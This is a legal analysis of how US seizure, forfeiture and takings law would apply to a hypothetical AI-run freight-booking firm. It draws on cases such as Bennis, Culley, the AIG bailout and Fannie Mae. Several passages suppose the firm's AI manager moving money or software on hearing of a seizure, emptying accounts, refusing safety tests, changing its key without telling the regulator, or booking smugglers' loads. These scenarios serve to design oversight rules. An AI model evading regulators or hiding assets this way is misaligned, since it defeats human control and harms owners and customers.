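These laws do not cover the freight firm. None of the permits it needs to arrange shipments allows a regulator to take over the company. Title II excludes any company that gets less than 85% of its revenue from financial activities, so the firm would qualify only if at least $1.7 billion of its $2 billion in revenue came from finance. It also makes $400 million a year, so it is hard to describe as being in danger of default. Even a judge who deferred heavily to the Treasury Secretary should reject a finding that the firm meets either requirement.

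Customers might leave an AI-run firm if they heard that officials were investigating it, but they do not keep their savings there, and their departure would not make it insolvent overnight. The government would instead justify acting quickly by citing the risk that AI managers would use any warning to move money or software. But Jackson relied on a long custom of seizing banks before holding a hearing, and no such custom exists for AI-run firms.

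The owners also never made Saratoga's bargain, because the government does not insure their customers and an ordinary company charter does not include consent to a takeover. If Congress created a power to seize AI-run firms after this one had grown to $10 billion, its owners could compare themselves to Pewee Coal and demand payment.

Silicon Valley Bank's depositors had more at stake than any other group, but they had little reason to oppose the seizure because the government protected their money. The freight firm's customers can't be protected in the same way, because they need trucks to arrive, and a refund would not help a shop with empty shelves. To keep them from objecting, officials would have to keep the AI systems running so that bookings continue. The FDIC could remove the bank's senior managers and rely on the staff below them, but the freight firm's AI systems do the work of both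 managers and staff.

### What a licensing law would need

Congress could supply much of what is missing by requiring large AI-run firms to hold a license that allows seizure under certain conditions. A company founded after the law passed would be in roughly Saratoga's position. Existing companies would be harder to bring in. Congress could offer them a benefit in return, such as a limit on their liability for the AI systems' mistakes, and give owners who disliked the terms time to sell. A judge might still doubt that the owners had accepted the license voluntarily if their only other choice was to close.

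The law would need grounds for seizure that apply to a profitable company. The savings rules in *Fahey* offer a model. Several of their ten grounds had nothing to do with insolvency, including unfit management, refusing to open the books to an examiner and disobeying a lawful order. For an AI-run firm, the equivalents might be blocking safety tests, continuing to operate after an order to stop, or changing the company's cryptographic key without telling the regulator. A judge could check facts like these in a day, but would find it much harder to decide by the deadline whether an AI system is dangerous more generally.

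*Mallen* suggests that someone independent should confirm the facts before the government acts. Title II requires votes by two agencies, but both are part of the government. A panel of outside examiners with regular access to the firm's records would be more convincing. Its findings would also give the judge evidence to review, since 24 hours is far too little time to investigate an unfamiliar AI system from scratch.

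It would be a mistake to copy Title II's notice rule, which requires the Secretary to tell the company about the decision before the judge rules. The risk of prison gives human directors a reason to keep quiet and leave the assets alone, but it might not deter an AI manager, which could use the 24 hours to empty the accounts. The law would have to make banks and computing providers freeze the company's money and software before the company received notice, and give the regulator a working copy of the key in advance.

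Automatic approval is the hardest part to defend for a solvent company. Waiting could destroy what the government is trying to save at a collapsing bank, but liquidating a healthy freight firm because a judge ran out of time could destroy $10 billion by mistake. A more defensible rule would let the deadline trigger only a conservatorship of perhaps 14 days. The conservator would have to keep the bookings running, and the owners would get a full hearing during that period.

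Suppose the freight firm held such a license and its AI manager refused to let examiners test it. The regulator could freeze the firm's accounts and file a petition, and a conservator could be in charge within 24 hours. If the owners won their hearing two weeks later, they would get back a company that had never stopped working, although officials would have had time to copy its software. If they lost, the regulator might sell the firm, and a hurried sale could bring in $6 billion instead of $10 billion. If the firm had no debts and the sale cost nothing, the average shareholder would receive $150,000 for stock that had been worth $250,000. Under the reasoning in *California Housing Securities*, the shareholder would probably have no claim to the missing $100,000.

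Congress might also copy Britain and tell a valuer to assume that the firm had already lost its license, which could leave little to value beyond its cash and equipment. If the seizure counted as a taking, American judges would probably resist that instruction, since the Supreme Court held in the New River coal case that judges rather than officials decide what payment is fair.

Even with such a law, a regulator might not use it in time. In its review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's managers and directors, but it also found that its own supervisors had not acted forcefully enough. Those supervisors were overseeing a badly run bank in one of the country's most closely supervised industries. Supervisors of the freight firm would have to act against a profitable company whose 3 million customers wanted it left alone.

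## Forfeited businesses and the innocent-owner defence

A prosecutor can take property linked to an offence even if the owner is solvent, holds no license and has done nothing wrong. Tina Bennis and her husband John had split the cost of a $600 Pontiac, according to the Institute for Justice's *Bennis v. Michigan (1996)*. Detroit police caught John in the car with a prostitute, and the county prosecutor brought a forfeiture case against the car. Tina had not known what he was using it for. She took her case to the Supreme Court and lost 5–4.

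In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bennis v. Michigan* (1996), Chief Justice William Rehnquist rejected Tina Bennis's two constitutional arguments against the forfeiture of a car she co-owned. He held that she had received due process because a long line of earlier cases allowed forfeiture based on how someone had used the property, even if the owner knew nothing about it. Her takings argument failed because the forfeiture had therefore lawfully transferred the car to Michigan, and a government does not have to pay for property it has lawfully acquired through a power other than eminent domain.

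Tina's lawyer wanted Michigan to pay her for her half of the car, but he did not deny that the state could take it. In the U.S. Supreme Court's transcript of the oral argument, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, who later joined the majority, objects that "you can't impound half a car" and wonders whether one innocent owner could make a guilty one immune.

*Bennis* suggests that if a government took the freight-booking firm by forfeiture instead of eminent domain, the owners' innocence alone would not give them a constitutional defence. Their protection would have to come mostly from statutes.

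### The defence Congress added in 2000

Criminal forfeiture requires a conviction, while civil forfeiture is a case against the property itself, often without charges against the owner, as the criminologist Nikos Passas explains in Tuccille's *Most Civil Forfeiture Victims Never See the Inside of a Courtroom* (2026). Four years after *Bennis*, Congress gave innocent owners a defence in most federal civil forfeiture cases, under section 983 of the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*.

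The defence has two branches. Someone who owned the property at the time of the offence can keep it by proving either that they

- did not know of the conduct that led to the forfeiture, or
- on learning of it, did all that anyone could reasonably expect to stop that use of the property.

An owner can satisfy the second branch by promptly reporting the offence to the police and withdrawing, or trying in good faith to withdraw, the wrongdoer's permission to use the property. Someone who acquired the property after the offence must instead have paid for it and had no reasonable cause to believe that the government could forfeit it.

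The government must first show by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) that the property is subject to forfeiture. If it claims that someone used the property to commit an offence, it must also prove a "substantial connection" between the property and the offence. The owner then has to prove innocence to the same standard.

The statute also solves Ginsburg's problem for a co-owner like Tina Bennis. The judge can divide the property, have the government sell it and pay the innocent owner their share, or let that owner keep it subject to a government lien. The statute would not have saved her Pontiac, because it covers only federal forfeitures and Michigan took the car under state law.

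An "owner" must have an interest in the specific property the government wants to seize. Tenants qualify, as do lenders with a mortgage or a recorded security interest. The definition excludes anyone with only a general unsecured claim against the owner. It also excludes nominees, who hold property in name but have no control over it, and most people who are looking after someone else's goods.

The defence does not apply to forfeitures under customs law, the tax code, food and drug law or the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which presidents use for sanctions. The customs exception matters to a freight firm accused of helping smugglers, although customs forfeitures mostly cover the smuggled goods and the vehicles that carry them. A president who could put an AI-run firm under a sanctions order would avoid section 983 altogether.

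### The wait

Agencies can complete many forfeitures without going to court unless someone objects. Section 983 sets the timetable:

1. The agency sends written notice to interested parties within 60 days of the seizure.
2. The owner files a claim under oath. The notice letter sets the deadline, which must be at least 35 days after the agency mails it.
3. The government has 90 days from the claim to file a complaint in court or return the property.

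If the agency uses all its time and the owner has the shortest permitted deadline and files on its last day, the wait is 60 + 35 + 90 = 185 days, or about six months, before the government has to take the case to court. An owner who files sooner waits less. The agency can extend the notice period by 30 days, and a court can extend it by 60 days at a time, in cases such as when notice might endanger someone or lead to the destruction of evidence. A court can also allow more time for the complaint.

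After the complaint, the owner has 30 days to file a claim in court and another 20 to answer the government's allegations. The statute sets no date for the trial, but state cases give some idea of how long owners can wait. In Virginia, half of the successful challenges lasted more than nine months and a quarter lasted more than 16 months, according to an Institute for Justice report that Tuccille quotes.

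If the government sends the notice late, it must return the property, though it can start again. If it misses the deadline for the complaint, it can no longer pursue civil forfeiture of that property over that offence.

Officials generally cannot use the out-of-court procedure for property worth more than $500,000, unless it is cash or something similar. They would therefore have to sue for most of the freight firm's assets, and if they sue within 60 days of the seizure, they don't have to send the notice letter. Even so, a long delay does more harm to a seized business than to a seized car. The firm would lose about $1 billion in bookings if the seizure stopped them for 185 days.

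Congress partly addressed this problem by letting owners ask for their property back while the case continues. One ground is that a business can't function without it. The owner must have a right to possess the property and enough local ties to make it likely that the property will be available at trial. The hardship must also outweigh the risk that someone will hide, damage or move the property. Cash and electronic funds normally don't qualify, but the U.S. Code makes an exception for money that forms "the assets of a legitimate business which has been seized".

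The agency has 15 days to respond to the request. The owner can then petition a judge, who normally has 30 days to rule. Those 45 days would cost the freight firm about $250 million in lost bookings if its systems were off throughout. The judge must refuse to release property likely to be used for further crimes. The owners would have trouble recovering the software while the same AI manager was running it, so they might have to offer to replace the manager or have outsiders monitor every booking.

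The statute also comes very close to the compromise a judge might look for under *Mathews*. If the government shows probable cause and persuades a judge that advance notice would put the property at risk, the judge can freeze the property for 14 days without telling the owner. An owner who asks for a hearing must get one before the freeze ends. Once the government files its complaint, the judge can also appoint a receiver or conservator to preserve the property. Prosecutors therefore already have a way to put someone else in charge of an AI-run firm, if they can plausibly argue that the whole business is subject to forfeiture.

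### Houses, cars and companies

The Constitution sets its own rules on when the owner gets a hearing, and they depend on whether the property can disappear. In January 1985 police found about 89 pounds of marijuana in James Daniel Good's home in Hawaii. He pleaded guilty to a drug offence, and four and a half years after the search the federal government seized the house and its four acres without warning him. It let his tenants stay but told them to send their $900 monthly rent to the U.S. Marshal.

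The U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. James Daniel Good Real Property* (1993) held, by five votes to four, that Good should have received notice and a hearing before the government seized his house. Applying the *Mathews* test, Justice Anthony Kennedy gave great weight to a person's control over their home. He also saw a serious risk of error when a judge heard only from the government. The government had little need to hurry, because a house cannot be moved out of reach. It could deter buyers by recording a notice, or get a court order against damaging the building. Kennedy left an exception for urgent cases. Congress has since gone further and generally forbids officials to seize land or buildings in a civil case until a court has ordered the forfeiture.

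Halima Culley lent her car to her son, and Lena Sutton lent hers to a friend. In February 2019 Alabama police arrested both drivers for drug offences and seized the cars. The state filed its forfeiture cases within two weeks, but Culley waited 20 months to get her car back and Sutton waited 15. Both won as innocent owners. They argued that the state should have held an early hearing on whether it could keep the cars while the cases were pending.

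In *Culley v. Marshall* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three against two women who wanted a preliminary hearing over their seized property. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that officials may seize movable property before a hearing if the owner could otherwise remove, destroy or conceal it. The Constitution then requires a timely forfeiture hearing, but not a separate preliminary one. Whether the hearing is timely depends on the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a faster hearing, and the harm the delay caused. Both women had been slow to press their cases, and they did not challenge the timing of the forfeiture hearing.

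A company has some property of each kind. An office building is like Good's house. Money and software are more like Culley's car, except that they can leave the country in seconds. Shares fall somewhere in between. A court could freeze an A-corp's public ownership register without rushing to seize the shares, so the owners would have a good argument for a hearing before the government took them. Their argument would be much weaker if the government seized the bank accounts. But the government would need the money and the software to control the business.

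The freight firm would still have a better complaint about delay than the two drivers had, because it could ask for an immediate hearing and prove the harm with daily booking figures. Some justices might also be sympathetic. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, voted against Culley but agreed with the three dissenters that larger questions remained about whether modern civil forfeiture satisfies due process. He wrote that Congress had created many of these powers only since the 1970s, so the government could not assume that old customs justified them. He also doubted that the *Mathews* test applies when the government tries to take someone's property. Five of the nine justices had thus expressed doubts about current practice in 2024, but those doubts do not bind lower courts.

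Congress has been slow to act on such doubts. The U.S. House of Representatives' *DUE PROCESS Act of 2016* (2016), a committee report, set out a bill to amend the section 983 timetable, but the bill did not become law. The later FAIR Act would have raised the government's burden of proof and ended forfeiture without a judge. The House Judiciary Committee unanimously supported it in 2023, but that Congress ended without passing it. The government's September 2025 text of section 983 lists no amendment after February 2016, and the February 2016 amendment only updated a list of sanctions laws.

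Colorado went further in June 2026, passing a law that pauses forfeiture cases until someone is convicted in a related criminal case and provides lawyers for owners who cannot afford them, according to Reason's *Colorado Becomes Second State To Create Right to an Attorney* (2026). Only three legislators voted against it. Reformers have mainly tried to help people who lose small sums. A simple state case costs about $3,300 to fight, nearly twice the median cash forfeiture of $1,678, so many owners give up. The freight firm has an incentive to fight, since $50 million in legal fees would be only 0.5% of its value.

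### Who can object when the owner is a company

Tina Bennis lost, but as a joint owner of the car she could contest its forfeiture in court. Federal courts, by contrast, have generally refused to let shareholders contest the forfeiture of corporate property, because a share gives its holder no interest in any particular bank account or piece of software. A court could therefore order the forfeiture of the freight firm's assets without having to consider whether its 40,000 shareholders were innocent.

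The company itself can file a claim, but whoever manages it then decides whether to fight. An AI manager that judged a settlement cheaper than a trial could give up assets that the shareholders wanted to defend. The shareholders might sue the directors afterwards for allowing it, but that separate case would not bring the assets back. Someone must also swear to the claim under penalty of perjury. An AI system cannot take an oath, so a human director would have to sign, and prosecutors could then question that person about what the directors knew.

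If the government tried to seize the shares instead, each shareholder would have standing. The government would face up to 40,000 people who could say they knew nothing about the smuggling, and thousands of others who had since bought shares from them. Prosecutors would probably avoid this by seeking the company's assets, unless a few people held most of the shares and had taken part in the offence.

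The other stakeholders' positions depend on their paperwork. A bank with a recorded lien on the firm's equipment counts as an owner under section 983, but a trucker awaiting payment for last week's delivery and an employee owed a month's wages are only unsecured creditors. Customers usually have no claim.

Criminal forfeiture is even harder for outsiders to challenge. Under 21 U.S.C. 853(n), a third party generally cannot join the defendant's trial and must wait until the court has ordered the forfeiture. They then have 30 days to file a petition, counted from when they receive notice or from its final publication, whichever is earlier. A judge hears the petition without a jury. The petitioner must prove either that their right to the property was better than the defendant's at the time of the offence, or that they later bought the property in good faith, without reasonable cause to think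 that the government could forfeit it.

Not knowing about the offence is no defence on its own. If a court convicted the freight firm, its shareholders would fail both tests, because their claim to the firm's software has never been better than the firm's own and buying shares does not count as buying the software.

### A fund that closed before its appeal

A firm can collapse before the courts reach a decision if the people it depends on leave. In August 1988 federal prosecutors in New York charged several people at Princeton/Newport Partners, a successful investment fund, under RICO, a racketeering law that allows the forfeiture of a defendant's interest in a business. They did not charge the partnership or its co-founder, the mathematician Edward Thorp. Investors and trading partners could see that the government might tie up the fund's money, and the fund's partners began to wind it up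 around the end of 1988.

A jury convicted the defendants in 1989. Two years later, in *United States v. Regan*, a federal appeals court threw out the racketeering and tax convictions but upheld some of the others. The partners had closed the fund long before the court ruled. Thorp had lost a profitable business without anyone accusing him of a crime. The innocent-owner defence would not have helped him, because no court had forfeited his share.

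The freight firm is less vulnerable than a fund to investors leaving, because its shareholders can't ask for their money back. They can only sell their shares to someone else, which lowers the share price but takes no cash out of the company. Its weak point would be the truckers, who could demand payment before each trip if they heard that prosecutors might freeze the firm's accounts. Without truckers willing to carry the loads, the AI systems could not book them. A public announcement of charges might therefore do much of the damage of a seizure before any judge had approved one.

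### Megaupload's customers

Megaupload let people store and share files online, and many of them used it to share films and music illegally. In January 2012 the United States charged the company and its founder, Kim Dotcom, with copyright crimes. Officials froze its money and took its website offline, so customers who had stored their own files there lost access to them.

One of them was Kyle Goodwin, who filmed high school sports in Ohio. He had kept copies of his videos on Megaupload, and his own hard drive had crashed. In 2012 he asked a federal court for his files. He had a stronger claim than most customers would have, because he wanted only property that was already his. The government replied that it had copied the evidence it needed and no longer controlled the servers, which belonged to a hosting company in Virginia. Megaupload could not pay that company for storage while its accounts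 were frozen. Goodwin was still seeking a ruling in 2017. By then, a Dutch hosting company had wiped hundreds of other servers that Megaupload had used.

Dotcom and his co-defendants had more money but did little better. Prosecutors brought a civil case for the company's assets, and the judge refused to consider the defendants' claims because they were staying abroad to avoid the criminal charges. An appeals court upheld that decision in 2016. The owners of an AI-run firm might also lose their chance to contest a forfeiture if they fled to another country, even if they had a good defence.

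The freight firm's customers own their shipping records and cargo, and a court might eventually order that these be returned. But the customers mostly need the booking service itself, which none of them owns. Even Goodwin, who could ask a judge to return what he had lost, waited more than five years.

### If a tenth of the freight firm's revenue is tainted

Suppose 10% of the freight firm's $2 billion annual revenue came from loads its AI systems had booked for smugglers. If prosecutors could prove an underlying offence, as every forfeiture requires, they could try to take very different amounts.

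The tainted bookings brought in $200 million. If the law treats the service itself as illegal, the government can claim the full $200 million. If it treats the service as lawful but illegally provided, the firm can subtract its direct costs. At the firm's usual profit margin of 20%, that would leave about $40 million, or somewhat more because overheads don't count as direct costs. Prosecutors would not need to trace each dollar, because within a year of the offence they can take other money from the same account, even if the firm has spent the original money.

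Losing $200 million would be painful but survivable. It is half a year's profit, or $5,000 for the average shareholder.

A government that wanted the whole company would need a broader theory. It could argue that the booking software was the tool of the crime, and that this allowed the government to forfeit the software and everything needed to run it. The owners would reply that 90% of the bookings were honest, and that the government had not shown a substantial connection between the offence and the whole business. The same AI systems handled every smuggled load, so a judge might accept that the software had such a connection. The connection would be harder to show for the firm's offices or its contracts with honest customers.

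Even if the government won that argument, the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines could still limit the forfeiture. The Supreme Court applied the ban to a forfeiture in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). A traveler had failed to report $357,144 that he was carrying out of the country. The money was lawful, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. The Court held, by five votes to four, that forfeiting the full $357,144 would be grossly disproportional to the offence. Section 983 now lets an owner raise the same objection in a civil case. The owner must prove the disproportion, and a judge who agrees must reduce or cancel the forfeiture.

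The forfeiture in *Bajakajian* was about 71 times the maximum fine. Federal law often allows a fine of up to twice the gain from an offence. For the freight firm, that would be $80 million if the gain is its profit on the smuggled loads, or $400 million if it is the revenue. The whole company is worth $10 billion, which is 125 times the first figure and 25 times the second. Forfeiting it for offences in a tenth of its business looks excessive by either measure, although judges do not use a fixed ratio and would treat weapons smuggling as far more serious than an unfiled customs form. The government might argue that the Excessive Fines Clause does not protect companies, a question the Supreme Court has never clearly settled.

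The limit may change. In July 2026 the Court agreed to hear the case of Kenneth Jouppi, who had lost a $95,000 plane in Alaska over a six-pack of beer (Schmad, 2026, *One six-pack of beer could significantly alter how the Constitution regulates law*). A ruling for Jouppi would make it easier for the freight firm's owners to save most of their company, while a ruling for Alaska would encourage prosecutors to ask for more.

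Either way, the limit applies to what the government keeps at the end. It does little to prevent a freeze or receivership during the case, and Princeton/Newport closed before it could benefit from its appeal. Prosecutors entitled to only $200 million could still do billions of dollars of damage by freezing everything while they worked out the figure. The owners' best early move would probably be to offer a bond, or set aside $200 million under court control, and ask the judge to leave the rest of the business alone.

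### Whether the owners "did not know"

Shareholders who had never seen a booking could truthfully say they did not know about the smuggling. They would rarely get to use that defence, because the company would be the claimant and the court would have to decide what the company knew.

When a manager at an ordinary firm knowingly books an illegal load, the law usually treats the firm as knowing about it too. An AI system is not an employee or any other kind of legal person, so the freight firm could argue that nobody knew about the illegal loads. Its directors had seen only monthly totals, and its 60 employees had never looked at the loads. If a judge accepted this argument, a company could protect its property by making sure that no human checked what its software was doing. Judges would have good reason to avoid that result, and could treat the AI system's records as the company's own, like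 incriminating letters in its filing cabinet. The A-corp's signature rule makes this easier, because it would be odd to hold a company to a contract its AI manager had signed while accepting that the company knew nothing about it.

Prosecutors could also accuse the directors of willful blindness. Courts generally treat people as knowing something if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it. Leaving decisions to an AI system would not be enough to prove this, since people delegate for many honest reasons. Switching off the system's fraud alerts after a run of suspicious bookings would be much stronger evidence.

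Once a director learned of the smuggling, the company would have to rely on the second branch. The director could follow the statute's advice about withdrawing permission almost literally, by narrowing the AI manager's permissions or having its key cancelled, and could also call the police. Founders who had given up any power to overrule the AI manager would be in a bad position. They could still try in good faith to stop the smuggling, but a judge might ask why they had set up a company they could not control.

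Even a well-meaning director would find the timing difficult. Smuggled loads would bring in about $550,000 a day, so spending a week on an internal investigation would add nearly $4 million of tainted revenue after the company indisputably knew about the smuggling. Shutting down every booking would stop that, but it would cost $5.5 million a day and strand honest customers. Section 983 requires only reasonable steps, which can include those an owner takes in consultation with the police. A director who blocked the suspicious routes on the first day, reported them and let investigators see the records would have a strong defence for the rest of the business.

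## What shareholders are owed: AIG, Fannie Mae and the 2026 plans to take AI stock

If the freight-booking firm's owners have broken no law, the government can still take their company by paying for it. The Takings Clause covers shares as well as land, so the owners could expect about $10 billion. But the federal government has found cheaper ways to take over companies or their profits. In 2008 it acquired most of the insurer AIG, and in 2012 it began collecting nearly all the profits of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. Shareholders in the three companies sued for tens of billions of dollars and have won $812 million. In 2026 politicians and lawyers were discussing how the government might get control of AI companies for less than they are worth.

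### Why the usual remedy is money

The requirement that a taking be for public use rarely stops a seizure. In *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), the Supreme Court let a Connecticut city take people's homes for a private redevelopment because the city expected it to bring jobs and tax revenue. *When a Bailout Is a Taking* (Morris, 2014) explains that the government needs only a legitimate purpose and a rational way of pursuing it, though it may not simply hand one private owner's property to another. A president who seized the freight firm to move military supplies would easily pass this test.

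Merrill (2025) goes further in *The Meaning of “Taken for Public Use”*, arguing that the phrase identifies when the government has to pay and does not limit what it can take. He argues that the government has to pay when it uses the property as an input to a public project. Courts have long excused the government from paying in other situations, such as when it collects taxes or acts against property that is harming the public.

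The exception for harmful property could matter a great deal to an AI-run firm. Officials who took over the freight firm to run it would owe the owners its full value. But if they shut it down because its AI systems were endangering people, they could argue they had only stopped a harmful use, and a court might agree that they owed nothing.

When the government has to pay for property, the market value it owes excludes any special value the property has to the government. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in *Boston Chamber of Commerce v. City of Boston* (1910) that compensation depends on what the owner lost, not what the taker gained. If the freight firm's software would save the army $3 billion a year, the owners would get what an ordinary buyer would have paid, but could not demand a share of the savings.

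The stock price is a good starting point for valuing shares that trade every day, but the government and shareholders could still disagree by billions. Rumors of a seizure might have pushed the price down. The Supreme Court held in *United States v. Virginia Electric & Power Co.* (1961) that the government can't benefit from a fall in value caused by its own plan to take the property, so a judge would have to estimate the share price without the rumors. Shareholders might also argue, as Porcaro points out, that anyone acquiring a whole company has to pay a premium. A 30% premium, which would not be unusual in a private takeover, would add $3 billion.

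Shareholders who want compensation sue under the Tucker Act, which, as Morris notes, sends claims for more than $10,000 to the Court of Federal Claims. A judge there decides without a jury and can award money, but generally can't order officials to return a company. Because owners can get paid this way, other courts usually refuse to block a taking that Congress has authorized.

In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the pesticide maker Monsanto objected to a federal law that let officials use its secret data to approve competitors' products. The Supreme Court accepted that trade secrets are property but left the law in place, because Monsanto could seek payment in arbitration and then in court. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) contrasts this with a Massachusetts law that made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. A federal appeals court struck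 that law down because it offered the companies no compensation.

The freight firm's owners could therefore hope for an injunction if Congress had not authorized the seizure, as in the steel case, or if it had left them no way to get compensation.

### AIG and the 79.9% stake

The insurer American International Group (AIG) had guaranteed large amounts of debt backed by risky mortgages. On Friday, September 12, 2008, it told the Federal Reserve Bank of New York that it urgently needed $13 billion to $18 billion. By the end of the weekend it needed more than $75 billion. On Tuesday the Reserve Bank offered to lend it $85 billion if the government received 79.9% of the company's equity.

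The Federal Circuit's *Starr International Company v. United States* (2017) describes the board meeting that followed. The chief executive told the directors that the Treasury Secretary intended to replace him as a condition of the loan. All but one thought the terms, though unfavorable, were better than bankruptcy, and the board accepted them. In return for the equity, AIG got $500,000 and the promise of the loan.

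AIG survived and repaid the loan, with about $6.7 billion in interest and fees. The government sold its shares by December 2012 for a gain of at least $17.6 billion. The whole rescue grew to $182.3 billion and earned taxpayers nearly $23 billion, according to Stempel (2017), *Greenberg’s Starr to Appeal AIG Bailout Case to Supreme Court*.

Maurice Greenberg, who ran AIG until 2005, controlled one of its largest shareholders, Starr International. In 2011 Starr sued the government, and more than 274,000 other shareholders eventually joined the case. They asked for over $20 billion. After a 37-day trial, Judge Thomas Wheeler of the Court of Federal Claims ruled in 2015 that the government had broken the law, because the Federal Reserve Act allowed the Reserve Bank to lend money in an emergency but not to take equity in return.

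He then awarded the shareholders nothing. He reasoned that without the loan AIG would have gone bankrupt and its shares would have been worthless, so the illegal deal had left the shareholders better off. He was applying the law on illegal exactions (money or property that officials take without legal authority), but his logic was the same as Holmes's. The government's $17.6 billion gain did not matter if the shareholders had lost nothing.

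Both sides appealed, and in May 2017 Starr lost even the finding of illegality, because the Federal Circuit decided that the shareholders had no standing. Starr had compared the deal to the physical seizure of four-fifths of its shares. The judges rejected the comparison because AIG had created new shares and the old shareholders still held all of theirs. Each old share now represented a smaller part of the company, but the law normally treats that loss as an injury to the company. Only AIG could sue over it, and its board had refused to in 2013. The court did not decide whether the government had been entitled to the stake.

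The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on March 26, 2018, according to SCOTUSblog's *Starr International Company Inc. v. United States*. That was nine and a half years after the board meeting. Dennis Kelleher, head of the nonprofit Better Markets, which had filed a brief in the case, told Stempel that regulators could now handle crises "without worrying about courts second-guessing them years later."

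A government that wanted the freight firm could ask it to issue new shares instead of taking the existing ones. To give the government 79.9%, the firm would have to issue almost four new shares for every old one. If the firm's total value stayed the same, the average shareholder's stock would fall in value from $250,000 to about $50,000. Under *Starr*, none of the 40,000 shareholders could bring a claim of their own.

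The directors would have to agree, and a company that makes $400 million a year does not need a rescue. So officials would have to create the pressure themselves, for example by threatening an export-control order like the one that forced Anthropic to shut off its newest models. If they did, they might be able to use Wheeler's reasoning again, and argue that a lawful shutdown would have made the firm worthless, so the shareholders had lost nothing by giving up most of it. A judge should be more skeptical of this argument than Wheeler was about AIG, because the government would have caused the danger it claimed to have removed.

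### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee home loans made by private banks. They began as parts of the government, but private investors had owned shares in them for decades when the housing market crashed. In July 2008 Congress passed a law that created the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) and let it take control of both companies as their conservator. The agency did so on September 6, with their boards' consent.

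The Treasury promised the companies up to $100 billion each, and later $200 billion. In return it got new preferred shares paying a 10% annual dividend on what it had put in, and the right to buy 79.9% of each company's common stock for a nominal price. By June 2012 the companies had drawn $187.5 billion and owed the Treasury $19 billion a year in dividends. They had sometimes borrowed from the Treasury to pay those dividends.

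On August 17, 2012, the FHFA and the Treasury changed the terms so that each company would pay the Treasury any net worth above a small reserve every quarter. People call this the net worth sweep. The companies' shares lost about $1.6 billion in value that day, according to FindLaw's *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. Federal Housing Finance Agency*. In 2013 the companies paid the Treasury $130 billion instead of $19 billion. By the end of 2022 they had paid $151.2 billion more than they would have under the old terms.

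The agencies said the change would stop the companies from borrowing to pay dividends. But two weeks before the announcement, they had received a report showing that the companies had just earned more in a quarter than they owed in dividends. The agencies then pushed harder to adopt the sweep. A jury later heard this evidence. Shareholders understandably suspected that the government wanted the profits.

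Nearly all of the shareholders' various claims failed. Some argued that the FHFA had exceeded its powers, but the Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Collins v. Yellen* (2021). The 2008 law let the agency act in its own interests, and so the public's, even when that was bad for the companies. It also barred courts from restraining a conservator that was using its lawful powers, so they could not stop the sweep.

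The takings claims also failed. According to Justia's summary, *Fairholme Funds, Inc. v. United States* (2022), the Federal Circuit dismissed both the shareholders' own claims and one that a shareholder had brought on the companies' behalf. The shareholders lacked standing to bring their own claims, much as in the AIG case. The claim on the companies' behalf failed because the 2008 law had ended the companies' right to keep the government away from their property, including their net worth. Bank owners had lost earlier cases for the same reason.

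Another group of shareholders tried again, asking for more than $133 billion. They relied on *Tyler v. Hennepin County* (2023), in which a Minnesota county had sold a woman's home over unpaid taxes and kept the money left over. The Supreme Court held that a government can't avoid the Takings Clause by passing a law that abolishes a traditional property right. The same appeals court rejected the shareholders' argument in *Fisher v. United States* (2025, available on FindLaw). It said its earlier ruling was consistent with *Tyler* because it had relied on decades of cases about regulated financial companies as well as on the 2008 law. The court also pointed out that the companies had consented to the conservatorship.

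This is bad news for the owners of any company that Congress might later decide to regulate. Investors had been buying Fannie Mae's shares since 1968, and the decisive law came into force less than six weeks before the takeover, whereas Saratoga Savings and Loan knew about the regulators' power when it opened. But the freight firm would have a decent argument, because the government has no history of taking over companies in its line of business. If a new law gave the government control of the firm, and the government then cited that law as its reason for not paying, that would look a lot like what *Tyler* forbids.

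One claim succeeded. Shareholders have a contract with their company, and every contract includes an implied promise not to frustrate the other side's reasonable expectations by acting arbitrarily. The shareholders argued that the FHFA had broken this promise by cutting them off from any future dividend. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), they sued in 2013, first went to trial in 2022 and won on August 14, 2023, after the first jury had failed to agree. The second jury awarded $612.4 million. National Mortgage Professional's *Shareholders Of Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac Awarded $612 Million* reports that $299.4 million was to go to holders of Fannie Mae's junior preferred shares, $281.8 million to holders of Freddie Mac's junior preferred shares and $31.2 million to Freddie Mac's common shareholders.

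Interest raised the total to $812 million. An appeals court upheld it on July 24, 2026, almost 14 years after the sweep began. Orrick's *D.C. Circuit affirms $812M judgment against FHFA over Net Worth Sweep* (2026) explains that the court also refused to let some shareholders claim $48 billion in restitution, because an order that large would have interfered with the conservator's powers. The government had collected an extra $151.2 billion by the end of 2022, so the judgment cost it about half a cent for each extra dollar. Here too the courts looked at what the owners had lost, and damages were low because the shareholders had to base them on the $1.6 billion fall in share prices on a single day.

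The appeals court also decided that the right to sue passed to whoever bought the shares later. An investor who sold in a panic in August 2012 would get nothing, while the buyer could collect. The freight firm's small shareholders would face the same risk if they sold on the day of a seizure. Many of them probably would sell anyway, since few people with $250,000 at stake can afford to wait 14 years.

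### Half of every large AI company

At the start of June 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont proposed in the *New York Times* that the public own half of the largest AI companies. *Government Ownership Isn't the Answer to AI Anxiety* (Huddleston and DeHaven, 2026) outlines his bill, the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. It would impose a one-time 50% tax on those companies, payable in stock. The government would then use its votes and board seats to block decisions it thought harmful and push for ones it thought beneficial.

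Sanders argued that AI companies had built their systems from other people's books, songs, journalism, code and conversations, mostly without permission or payment, and had in effect stolen this work. He said that since everyone's knowledge had gone into AI, everyone should share in the wealth.

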